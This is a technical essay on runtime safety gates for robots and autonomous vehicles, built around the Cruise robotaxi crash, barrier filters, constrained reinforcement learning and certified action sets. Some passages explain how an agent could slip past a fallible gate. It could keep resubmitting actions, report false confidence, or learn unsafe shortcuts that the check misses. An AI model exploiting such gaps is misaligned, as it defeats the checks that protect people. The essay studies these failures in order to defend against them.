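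The software chose between pulling over and staying still partly based on where the impact occurred. Just before the collision, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre should end, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map, so it kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

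As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its movement, and one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction, and its fallbacks for malfunctions brought the car to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

Cruise's car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this only means a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. After a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Koopman also argues that the car should wait briefly for remote staff, which would amount to a latch that a human releases. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already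 pulling over.

The argument for moving is that a stationary car blocks traffic and emergency vehicles, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for both. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design. But the case for waiting after a collision is strong, because a short delay usually does little harm and moving can kill someone trapped under the car.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, so road testing would probably not have revealed it. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car still. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the behaviour after collisions and Cruise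 had ceased operations, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

### Does the fallback have to be proved safe in advance?

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers prove the fallback safe before the machine runs. When the machine's dynamics and safety limits are linear, they can compute a suitable fallback directly. For nonlinear machines, there is no such direct method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore propose using an unverified fallback and checking its plans while the machine is running. Each control cycle has four steps:

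1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner produces a sequence of commands that starts with the agent's command.
3. The gate predicts what the sequence would do. If the machine would stay within its safety limits throughout, and also if it repeated the last command forever, the gate stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence.

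If the new sequence fails the check or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old sequence. The machine starts with a safe sequence, the gate replaces it only with another safe one, and carrying out the first command leaves the rest of the sequence safe. This proves that the machine stays safe even if both the agent and the planner are faulty.

The proof requires a safe sequence at the start, a gate that never accepts an unsafe one, and an accurate model of the machine and its disturbances. It doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, although a bad planner makes the gate override the agent more often. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe sequence.

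Tests of the design used simulated F-16s, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the planner. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time check, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500, and fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. A margin of half a foot is enough only when the model is exact, as it was in these simulations.

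The checks could also take too long to compute. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If checks often finish late, the aircraft remain safe but spend more time following stored plans than the agent's commands.

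An accurate model is the hardest condition to meet. In the Cruise crash, a run-time check based on the car's own data would have wrongly placed the woman beside the car, and might well have approved the pull-over. A proof done in advance would not have helped either if it assumed that the car knew where she was.

Hobbs and colleagues see advantages in simple, predefined manoeuvres, which engineers can verify beforehand and people find easier to understand and trust. A predefined manoeuvre is the better choice for a warehouse robot that only has to brake. An unverified planner is more useful when no single manoeuvre is always safe, such as when fifteen aircraft are converging on the same point.

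## When should strict compliance outrank smooth operation?

Each time a gate overrides the agent, the machine loses some performance and may move more abruptly. Designers who ask for smoother operation may want motion without jolts, or they may want safety and performance to trade off gradually, so that a large enough gain can justify a small risk. A hard constraint rules out this trade-off but still allows gentle motion if the gate acts early enough.

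### Limits on average cost

Researchers usually express the gradual trade as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward r for each step. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget B. The designer then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

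maximise E[Σ δᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ δᵗ cₜ] ≤ B.

E is the average over all the ways a run could turn out, t counts the steps, and δ is a discount factor of at most 1. If δ is below 1, later steps count for less.

Because the budget applies to the average, individual runs can still contain violations. If a collision ends the run and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows the warehouse robot to hit someone on one trip in a hundred. At 500 trips a day, that is five collisions a day. Kushwaha and Biron describe this kind of constraint as weaker than a hard one and distinguish it from a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run contains any violation.

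Discounting can make the limit almost meaningless. With δ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps (50 seconds) into a trip has a discounted cost of only 0.0066, so a robot that hit someone at that point on every trip would still meet the budget of 0.01.

In theory, setting the cost budget to zero rules out violations. Costs cannot be negative, so if their average is zero, the probability of a violation is zero. But training software estimates that average from a limited number of runs. By the rule of three, even 3,000 runs without a collision are consistent with one collision per thousand runs.

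Many training methods turn the budget into a penalty by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusting the multiple until the average cost fits the budget. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the multiple can oscillate during training. Studies that share simple benchmarks report that hard filters usually have no or almost no violations in use, while policies trained with reward penalties violate constraints at rates of 1% to 10%.

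### A tuned penalty against a gate

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared a penalty with a gate in a simulation of software agents spending a fixed budget. Under the penalty rule, an agent took an action if its value exceeded a fixed multiple of its cost. With a small multiple, the agents spent 1.7 times the budget, and with a large one they left much of it unused. When Besanson tuned the multiple so that average spending matched the budget, the agents still overspent in 91.5% of simulated runs. The gate forecast the cost of each action and allowed it only if enough money remained to cover the forecast. Under the gate, the agents never overspent and used 99.9% of the budget.

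The size of the difference depends on how the simulation was set up. If spending varied symmetrically around the budget, a rule that met the budget on average would overspend about half the time, not 91.5% of the time. The penalty rule also ignored how much money was left. A penalty that rose as the money ran out would do better, and if it rose high enough at the limit to prevent further spending, it would work as a gate.

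The test shows that a rule can comply on average and still fail in most individual runs, which is equally possible for a robot. It is much weaker evidence of how well a gate would protect a physical machine, because software can add up spending exactly and refusing a purchase leaves the total unchanged, whereas a robot keeps moving after the gate refuses a command.

Even when the gate limits spending, it is only as reliable as its cost forecast. Besanson tested prompts that produced outputs eight times longer than usual. The gate admitted all of them, and they cost 3.8 times the limit it had calculated.

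### When a finite penalty is enough

A large enough penalty can enforce a constraint completely under some conditions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives one such condition for a setting where, at each step, an agent chooses whether to act alone or ask a human, and the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct an action only if the agent asks, so the agent does not have to pass through a gate. Safety depends on a reward shared by the agent and the human, which subtracts a penalty P for each unsafe action and small costs for asking and overseeing, totaling at most k per step.

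Suppose that every policy capable of a violation commits one with probability at least η. The theorem states that the best policies are all safe if

P > k / ((1 − δ)η).

In the proof, a safe policy loses at most k per step, or k/(1 − δ) in total after discounting, while an unsafe policy loses at least Pη. If Pη is larger, no unsafe policy can be the best. With k = 0.2, δ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the penalty P has to exceed 2,000. If η is one in a million, P has to exceed 20 million.

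The proof applies the full penalty to every violation, although the reward discounts later ones. We can correct this by assuming that any unsafe policy commits a violation within T steps with probability at least η, and dividing the required penalty by δᵀ. For T = 500, this raises the required penalty from 2,000 to about 304,000.

The other conditions are harder to meet on a real robot. At least one safe policy must exist, and training must find a global optimum, whereas practical methods may stop at a local one. The shared reward also has no term for doing the job. If the agent could earn up to R per step from deliveries, k in the formula would become R + k. The most serious difficulty is η, because a robot whose speed can vary continuously may have some policies that cause a collision once in a hundred trips and others that cause one in a billion, with no lower limit above zero on the probability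 of a collision.

A finite penalty is therefore most convincing in a small problem with a limited number of policies and known probabilities. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an agent crossed a grid containing lava with P = 50 and k = 0.2. The formula would guarantee safety there only if every unsafe policy entered the lava at least 40% of the time, but training eliminated violations anyway. However, a designer would have learned this only by letting the agent enter simulated lava many times.

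### Chatter and abrupt corrections

A gate can enforce its constraint perfectly and still make a machine move badly. A switching gate can chatter, as the warehouse robot's did when it kept alternating between braking and accelerating. Barrier filters adjust commands gradually, but they too can change a command sharply when the constraint becomes active.

Sensor noise makes this worse. Suppose the warehouse robot takes ten distance readings a second, each wrong by up to 1 centimetre. A speed calculated from two consecutive readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, and an acceleration calculated from successive speeds by up to 4 m/s², twice what full braking can produce. A gate that uses these numbers may brake hard in one cycle and release the brakes in the next, although nothing in the aisle has changed.

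In simulations reported in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), noise made the commands of two standard barrier filters swing between their limits, and each filter had a safety rate of 64%. Smoothing the signals outside the filter eliminated the swings, but the safety rate fell to zero because the safety condition no longer included the command the filter could change. Building the smoothing into the safety condition worked better. One version reached a safety rate of 92%, and a delay in the start of full braking kept it from going higher.

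The safe set has to account for any braking delay that smoothing adds. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 0.56 metres for an emergency stop. If smoothing delays the brakes by 0.2 seconds, it needs 0.86 metres. If the gate still used 0.56 metres, the robot would move more smoothly but would sometimes hit people.

Jerky motion can also be dangerous in itself, especially for robots that have to balance. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* that sudden actions and rapid oscillations can make a humanoid unstable and wear out its hardware. They trained a walking policy with explicit limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which commands change. The limits were tight for the arms and looser for the legs, which have to react to uneven ground. On a real humanoid, upper-body commands changed 2.5 times more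 slowly than under a policy trained with smoothness rewards instead of limits. When the robot carried a 1.2-kilogram load, an operator had to intervene to keep it stable under the reward-based policy but not under the constrained one.

These limits were constraints in training, and no gate enforced them afterwards. In simulation, the robot still broke the limits on acceleration and command changes in 0.10% to 0.16% of steps. A stricter setting cut this to 0.06% or less but raised the average error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s.

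### What smooth filters give up

One way to avoid abrupt takeovers is to mix the agent's action with the fallback's. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the rule

executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × fallback's action,

where the weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes riskier. Sha, who developed the Simplex principle, is one of the co-authors. Their main motive is learning. When an ordinary gate replaces an action, the outcome does not depend on what the agent proposed, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. With mixing, the agent's proposal still has some effect unless w is 1. Mixing also reduces the random variation that the agent uses to explore, so it experiments less when danger is close.

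A mixture of two commands may be unsafe even when it stays within the actuators' limits. In the earlier example of the warehouse robot 0.7 metres from a person, mixing the agent's acceleration of 1 m/s² with full braking at w = 0.3 makes the robot accelerate at 0.1 m/s², and it can no longer stop in time. Mixing steering commands can be worse, because if the agent would pass a pillar on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average may drive straight into it. Cao and colleagues choose w to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a set tolerance, using an approximation of how the safety margin changes between the two actions. They also keep checks that can trigger a full takeover, and a machine near people would need those checks.

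Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, smooth the barrier filter instead. They multiply its usual correction by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches the edge of the safe set. Suppose the factor starts to grow when the gap that would remain after the warehouse robot made an emergency stop falls below 1 metre. When the robot is 1 metre from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s, the more cautious of the two barrier filters described earlier brakes at 1.42 m/s². The smooth version applies 59% of the usual correction and brakes at 0.43 m/s². At 0.7 metres, the factor is 95%, and the smooth version brakes at 1.67 m/s², compared with 1.82 m/s² for the cautious filter.

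Smaili and Berkane prove that their filter still keeps the machine in the safe set, but it does not enforce the barrier condition's limit on how quickly the machine may approach the edge. It also makes some commands that already met the condition slightly less cautious. The proof does not include actuator limits, so engineers would have to check separately that the brakes can deliver the correction when needed.

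Other remedies for chatter have narrower uses. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a filter that still chattered near the boundary despite smoothed hysteresis. It also describes a design with an extra buffer, which avoided the chatter but applied to fewer problems.

The simplest remedy for the warehouse robot is to keep the hard gate unchanged and brake earlier. Braking gently at 1 m/s² from 1.5 m/s takes 1.13 metres. If an ordinary controller starts braking at that distance, the robot stops smoothly and the emergency brakes remain available in case someone steps out of a side aisle. This slows deliveries without reducing safety.

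### When constraints conflict

Suppose the warehouse robot also carries fragile goods that may break if it brakes harder than 1 m/s², so a rule caps braking at that rate. A person steps out 0.7 metres ahead while the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s. The cautious barrier filter requires braking of at least 1.82 m/s². No command satisfies both limits, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Unless the designers have planned for this, the software may return an error instead of the braking command the robot needs.

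The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the gate may exceed a limit at a price. Write u for the acceleration, with braking negative, s for the slack and K for a large price. The gate then solves:

minimise (u − u_agent)² + Ks², subject to u ≤ −1.82, u ≥ −1 − s and s ≥ 0.

The solution is u = −1.82 and s = 0.82, so the robot brakes hard enough to protect the person but risks the goods. If the designers had allowed slack in both limits with the same high penalty, the gate would have braked at about 1.41 m/s², halfway between the two limits, and broken both rules. Adding slack to the collision rule makes it a soft constraint, even if people still call it a safety constraint.

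Kushwaha and Biron warn that designers set the penalty for using slack without a firm basis, and that slack may conceal systematic errors in the model. If worn brakes keep forcing the gate to use slack, the robot may appear to work normally while its safety margin disappears. Engineers should therefore record each use of slack and investigate frequent use.

A priority ordering prevents a less important rule from weakening a more important one. The gate first finds all the commands that satisfy the hard constraints. It then narrows these to the ones that satisfy the most important soft constraint, and repeats this for each soft constraint in order of importance. If none of the remaining commands satisfies a soft constraint, the gate keeps those that break it least. Finally, it selects the remaining command closest to the agent's proposal.

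*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) adds a guaranteed limit to this idea. Its method computes the states from which a machine can reach its target under the worst disturbance while never breaking a hard constraint and breaking a soft one for at most Q seconds in total. An extra state variable tracks the time spent breaking the soft constraint. With Q = 0, the soft constraint becomes hard. The paper demonstrates the method in simulated landings, including an aircraft's emergency descent after its propulsion fails.

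The limit on total violation time is stronger than a penalty on slack because it holds even in the worst case covered by the model. But it counts only time, so a second slightly over a temperature limit counts as much as a second far over it. Tracking violation time also adds a variable, which enlarges the grid, and grid size already restricts reachability analysis to small systems.

Ranking constraints by priority cannot resolve a conflict between two hard constraints, as when a person is in front of the robot and a forklift is about to hit it from behind. The robot may have a safe response to each danger alone but none that avoids both. Engineers have to compute one safe set for all the hard constraints together, so that the gate keeps the robot out of such positions.

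### The case for soft constraints

Many limits are soft by nature. Mballo and colleagues give the example of battery limits, which a vehicle can exceed briefly to meet an urgent need for power, though doing so shortens the battery's life. Limits on a helicopter engine's torque and temperature protect the engine and make flight safer overall, but a pilot may have to exceed them in a forced landing, and a gate that enforced them strictly could then cause a crash.

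Hard constraints can also require knowledge that no one has, because a worst-case guarantee needs bounds on every disturbance. If engineers set the bounds wide enough to cover any conceivable gust of wind, the safe set of a small drone may be empty, and the gate would never let it take off. A limit on the probability of failure may then be the only useful guarantee.

Soft constraints also suit training in simulation, where a collision hurts no one and can teach the agent something. Kushwaha and Biron recommend soft penalties during training and a hard filter in operation. However, they also report that using filters during training on simple tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, reduced the number of samples needed to reach a given level of safety by 30% to 60%, because the agent spent less time on unsafe runs.

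Strict enforcement also leaves work unfinished. When Besanson cut the budget to half of what a set of real workloads normally used, the gate prevented any overspending, but only 14% of the jobs were completed. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but when a robot brings emergency medicine to a hospital ward, a refusal can also cause harm, and the designers have to count that harm when they set the rules.

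A more fundamental objection is that no real constraint is completely hard. Brakes fail and sensors give wrong readings, so even the strictest gate has some probability of letting the robot hit someone. A designer might conclude that it is more honest to choose an acceptable probability and optimise for it.

The objection is right about probabilities, but it leaves out the effect of changing stakes. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 1,000. An agent that maximises points will accept a collision risk of up to 1% to complete the delivery. If the operator doubles the value of deliveries before Christmas, the agent will accept a risk of up to 2%. With a hard constraint, the rule for admitting actions stays the same however valuable the delivery is, and the remaining risk comes from faults and wrong assumptions.

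### Choosing between hard and soft

Severity and reversibility determine whether a constraint should be hard or only carry a penalty. A penalty makes sense if the operator can make up for a violation later, for example by replacing a battery or broken goods. It makes little sense when a violation could kill someone, because faster deliveries cannot make up for a death. Some reversible violations also need a hard limit because their effects accumulate, as when a motor repeatedly overheats.

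The gate can enforce a hard constraint only if its model's errors stay within known bounds and its fallback works from every state the gate allows. The table applies these criteria to several requirements.

| Requirement | Harm from a violation | Can a gate enforce it? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not drive into a person | Possibly fatal | Yes, if the assumptions about brakes and sensors hold | Hard constraint |
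| Brake gently to protect fragile goods | Replaceable goods | Usually, except in emergencies | Soft constraint, ranked below collisions |
| Keep the battery within its recommended range | Shorter battery life | Yes | Soft constraint with a limit on total violation time |
| Do not let a humanoid fall on anyone | Serious injury | Only partly, because cutting the power can cause a fall | Hard constraint, enforced by keeping people out of reach |
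| Do not hand a child a knife | Serious injury | Not reliably, because a classifier can miss the danger | Hard constraint, enforced by keeping knives away from the robot |

The last two rows are the difficult cases, because the harm is severe enough to require a hard constraint that the gate cannot enforce alone. It is better to narrow the operating domain until the constraint can be enforced, for example with a lower speed, a fence or a locked drawer, than to replace the constraint with a penalty. A penalty can always be calculated, but it would allow more violations, and the harm is just as severe when the model is poor.

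The same criteria apply to jerky motion. If a hard stop would only break goods, the gate should brake as hard as necessary to avoid a person. If the stop could throw a heavy load onto someone or make a humanoid fall, gentle braking also becomes a hard constraint. The robot then has to move slowly enough, and keep far enough from people, that it can always stop gently.

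## When does the guarantee hold whatever the agent proposes?

A gate is attractive mainly because developers could replace the agent without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues identify the conditions under which this is possible and prove a limit on the risk that remains when they hold. One widely used method of checking actions does not meet these conditions, because it tests each proposal separately and lets the agent try again after a refusal.

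### How retries defeat a fallible check

Suppose a gate uses a statistical test that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. The test might be a neural network that scores actions, or a batch of random simulations. If the agent proposes one unsafe action, there is a 5% chance that the robot carries it out. But modern planners often generate many candidates, and submit another whenever the gate refuses one. If all the candidates are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits at least one of k candidates is

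1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. Wan and colleagues call this selection inflation. It doesn't require a hostile agent, only one that keeps proposing different actions.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If every test relies on the same wrong distance reading, all the candidates pass or fail together and the chance stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, the chances add up, reaching 50% with 10 candidates and 100% with 20.

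A designer could keep the total error rate at 5% by allowing at most 10 tries and cutting each test's error rate to 0.5%, provided the agent has no information about which actions the test gets wrong. A learned agent may gain that information, because training reinforces any unsafe shortcut that passes the gate and earns a reward.

### The certified set

In Wan and colleagues' solution, the gate computes a certified set in each cycle before it checks any proposal. This set contains every action the gate will admit. An action is viable if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to keep the machine safe. The certified set is sound if every action in it is viable in the machine's true state.

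When the warehouse robot is 0.7 metres from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s, the certified set with perfect sensors contains every command from −2 m/s² (full braking) to −0.16 m/s². If the distance reading may be wrong by 5 centimetres either way, the true distance could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75 metres. At 0.75 metres the robot could accelerate at 0.46 m/s², but at 0.65 metres it must brake at 0.80 m/s² or harder. The gate cannot determine the true distance, so it certifies only the commands that are viable at every distance in the range, from −2 to −0.80 m/s².

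The gate now rejects every command outside this set, however many the agent submits. The set may still be unsound, for instance if the true distance is only 0.6 metres. But that error exists before the agent proposes anything, and more proposals add no new errors.

For the guarantee to hold whatever the agent proposes, the whole certified set has to be sound, meaning that it contains only viable actions. The gate admits only actions in this set, so the machine can carry out a non-viable proposal only if the set is unsound. The probability of carrying out such a proposal is therefore no higher than the probability that the set is unsound. The two probabilities are equal for the worst possible agent, which has enough information to find and propose a non-viable action whenever the set contains one.

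The proof assumes a worst-case agent that has access to the true state, the sensor noise and the certified set. No real agent has this much information, so the result covers retries, retraining and deliberate sabotage. But the result concerns only non-viable actions, and some of those are harmless, so an unsound set doesn't always lead to an accident.

Several gates described earlier already compute a certified set. For a barrier filter, the set is the commands that satisfy its condition, and for a switching gate, it is the actions that pass its fixed test. Testing actions one at a time is harmless if a fixed calculation produces every result from the same state estimate. The inflation appears when each test adds its own random error.

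### What the no-bypass rule has to cover

The theorem also requires the no-bypass rule, because any bypass adds its own risk. If the agent drove the motors directly on one shift in a thousand and caused a collision each time, the risk of a collision would be at least one in a thousand per shift, however good the gate was.

The agent must not be able to enlarge the certified set either. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the agent reports high confidence. An agent that always reports high confidence would never be checked. The gate can safely use the agent's suggestions to narrow the set, because removing actions from a sound set cannot make it unsound.

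Designers could easily break this part of the rule by accident. If the gate takes its distance estimates from a neural network it shares with the agent, retraining the agent also changes those estimates. The operator would then have to repeat the safety argument, even though nobody changed the gate's code.

### A risk budget for one shift

Over a whole mission, the theorem limits the probability that the machine breaks its safety rule to at most

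Γ + Σε + η.

- Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the gate's estimated range at any time during the mission.
- ε is the probability, in one control cycle, that the gate certifies an action that is not viable for every state in that range. Σ adds up these probabilities over all the cycles.
- η is the probability that the design-time certificate fails. The certificate is the evidence, gathered before deployment, that viable actions keep the machine safe and that the fallback works whenever the gate calls on it.

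If none of these failures happens, every proposal the machine carries out is viable and every fallback starts from a state it can handle, so the machine never breaks the rule. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, so its chance is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related.

Suppose the warehouse operator accepts a risk of 10 in a million that a robot hits someone during an eight-hour shift. At ten control cycles a second, the shift has 288,000 cycles. The operator might divide the risk as follows.

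| Term | What fails | Allowance per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The true distance or speed leaves the estimated range at least once | 5 in a million |
| Σε | The gate certifies an action that its own rule excludes | 0 |
| η | The brakes, the fallback or the model fall short of the certificate | 5 in a million |
| Total | | 10 in a million |

This zero chance of error per cycle is possible if the gate uses a fixed calculation instead of random samples and the software carries it out correctly, which engineers have to verify separately. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of error per cycle would add up to 288 in a million over the shift, almost 29 times the whole budget. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the state estimate be the only statistical part of the gate.

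This budget is not especially strict. It would allow up to 11 collisions a year across a thousand robots working three shifts a day. To bring that limit below one a decade, the operator would have to make every allowance more than a hundred times smaller.

All three terms must also hold for every possible agent, which I think is the most demanding part of the theorem. In the earlier example, one emergency stop in 10,000 fails. An agent that triggers a stop every hundred hours therefore adds 8 in a million to the risk per shift, which already exceeds the allowance for η. An agent that triggers one every minute adds almost 5%. Since η has to cover both agents, it is at least that high, and the guarantee is very weak.

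The operator can solve this by limiting how often the agent can trigger the fallback. For instance, the gate could take the robot out of service for the rest of the shift after one emergency stop. The failure rate for stops would then have to be below 5 in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes about 600,000 test stops without a failure, which twenty robots each making one stop a minute would complete in about three weeks. Without such a limit, the safety case depends on how the agent behaves, which supports Hobbs and colleagues' view that developers still need some confidence in the agent itself.

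### Keeping the true state inside the estimated range

Engineers often underestimate Γ by treating each measurement separately. Suppose a robot's state consists of 13 quantities, each with an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. Wan and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed errors, each interval must extend 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96, for all 13 to contain the true values at least 95% of the time.

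The chance of an error also adds up over time. A range that has a 99.9999% chance of being right in each cycle could still have up to a 29% chance of being wrong at some point in the shift. The gate can instead use a time-uniform range, which comes with a single probability of ever being wrong during the mission.

The range must also hold wherever the agent takes the machine. If a sensor's error has a known maximum, a range built from that maximum meets this requirement. A statistical range meets it only if its proof depends on the sensor noise and not on how the agent chose its actions. That is hard to show for a camera, because its error depends on the scene, and a new agent may drive towards a sunlit doorway that the old one avoided.

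Once engineers have a range, a measurement-robust filter can take it into account. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops this approach for systems that estimate their state with a learned model, and relates the model's worst-case error to how densely its training data cover the possible states. The filter uses the barrier condition described earlier, but evaluates it at the estimated state x̂ and subtracts a penalty:

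∇h(x̂) · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − (p + q‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

Both p and q are proportional to the largest possible estimation error. The term q‖u‖ grows with the size of the command because an error in the state estimate can also cause an error in the estimate of how strongly the command acts on the machine. If the state estimate is exact, both terms are zero and the ordinary condition remains.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a Segway that had to stop within 2 metres of its starting point. A camera estimated the Segway's position, and the researchers used motion-capture data to set the maximum error in that estimate at 0.4 metres. They drove the Segway towards the limit at 1 m/s. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter,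 both positions stayed within the limit.

Without the motion-capture system, the ordinary filter's records would have shown a safe run. An operator therefore can't confirm that a gate works from its logs alone. The robust filter has a similar weakness, because its proof does not cover a camera error of 0.5 metres in lighting the researchers did not test.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

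Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives an error limit from recorded runs, without assuming a particular distribution for the errors. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use it to protect a simulated vehicle that has only noisy measurements of its position. They recorded 500 runs and found the largest estimation error in each. For a 5% risk, the limit is the 476th smallest of these 500 errors. With a probability of at least 95%, the error in a new run stays within this limit at every sampling time.

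Their guarantee covers a whole five-second run, which is much more useful than a separate 95% for each moment. They also allow for growth in the error between samples, and enlarge the obstacles to match. But the guarantee has several conditions:

- The new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it comes from the same mix of conditions, with the same agent and the same gate.
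- Researchers must have the true state for the recorded runs, for example from a simulator or a motion-capture system.
- The 95% is an average over runs. If one run in ten takes place in fog, a limit that holds in 99% of clear runs and only 60% of foggy ones still meets it.

The condition about the agent conflicts with the aim of replacing the agent freely. Wan and colleagues point out that a limit calibrated on one agent's runs does not automatically apply to other agents. Jahanshahi and Chen's own example is an exception, because the commands cancel out of the equations for the estimation error. Replacing the agent would therefore not change the errors, as long as the noise did not depend on where the agent drove.

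Strict targets also require many recordings. To support the warehouse robot's allowance of 5 in a million per shift, the method would need at least 199,999 recorded shifts, or about 1.6 million hours. Testing the agent is slow for the same reason, but here the operator would not have to start again with each new agent if the errors really did not depend on the agent.

People make calibration harder because they respond to the robot. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulates a car that meets someone crossing the road, either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The car's filter continually estimates which, and guards only against movements consistent with the likely types. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to cause accidents, this filter was safe 94.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for one that made no estimate.

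Hu then ran 20,000 trials to certify a slightly more cautious version. The car failed in 438 of them, which supports a claim of at least 97.34% safety. Hu repeated the test after excluding starting situations in which a classifier predicted that the car would misjudge the person. This cut the failures to 107 and raised the certified figure to 99.21%. The car had misjudged the person in 101 of the 107 failures, so the filter's main weakness was still its information about people.

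These percentages apply only to the one simulated person in the tests. Hu argues that less aggressive people would normally cause fewer failures, which seems plausible but is an expectation from experience, not part of the proof. The proof also assumes that the filter's actions do not change how people behave, which is doubtful when a pedestrian can see a car brake.

Other methods offer weaker guarantees that are easy to mistake for one covering a whole mission. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) proves safety, with a chosen probability, for the interval between two measurements. To extend this over several intervals, it must assume that a new measurement never shifts the robot's estimate straight into the unsafe region. That assumption can fail in practice, for example when a new measurement shows that a person is already too close. *Safe Control using Learned Safety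 Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes methods that limit only how often errors exceed their bounds on average over time. At ten cycles a second, a 1% limit would allow an average of one such error every ten seconds.

### When the sensors cannot tell two situations apart

Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every gate when two situations produce similar sensor readings but require different decisions. Better statistics cannot make up for the information missing from those readings.

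Suppose a car needs two seconds to pass in front of someone who is 6 metres from its path. In Hu's model, a pedestrian can approach at up to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s. In two seconds the pedestrian could cover 4 metres and the rider 16, so driving on is safe only if the person is a pedestrian.

Let α be the probability that the gate lets the car drive on when the person is a rider, and β the probability that it refuses when the person is a pedestrian. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two situations. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that any pattern of readings has in one situation and in the other, so it is 0 if the readings are indistinguishable and 1 if they always reveal the answer. Then

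α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The gate's decision depends on the readings, so its probability of letting the car drive on can differ by at most δ between the two situations. That probability is 1 − β for a pedestrian and α for a rider, so α ≥ 1 − β − δ.

Suppose a camera reports a platform under the person's feet for 30% of riders and, by mistake, for 10% of pedestrians, so δ is 0.2. If the gate may let the car drive on for at most 1% of riders, the inequality implies that it must refuse for at least 79% of pedestrians. That figure is only a minimum, and the best possible rule for this camera refuses for about 98.7% of them.

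More measurements can help. Twenty independent images would raise δ to about 0.76. But if a parked van hides the person's feet, both situations produce the same images, and δ stays at 0 no matter how many images the camera takes. An adversary can exploit this kind of ambiguity. In Hu's simulation, the trained opponent learned to move so that the car stayed nearly undecided between the two possibilities.

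Wan and colleagues describe three safe ways to deal with the ambiguity. Designers can rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by banning Segways from the site. The gate can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as slowing down. If no action is safe in both, the fallback takes over. All three restrict what the machine can do, so if the gate follows these rules, poor sensors lead to more refusals rather than more accidents.

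### Model errors

The certificate behind η depends on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. One remedy is a more detailed model, but it can take a lot of work to build and is sometimes less accurate than the simpler one. The other, used by several of the gates described earlier, is to guard against every disturbance within stated bounds. If the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and corners, a barrier filter only has to check the corners.

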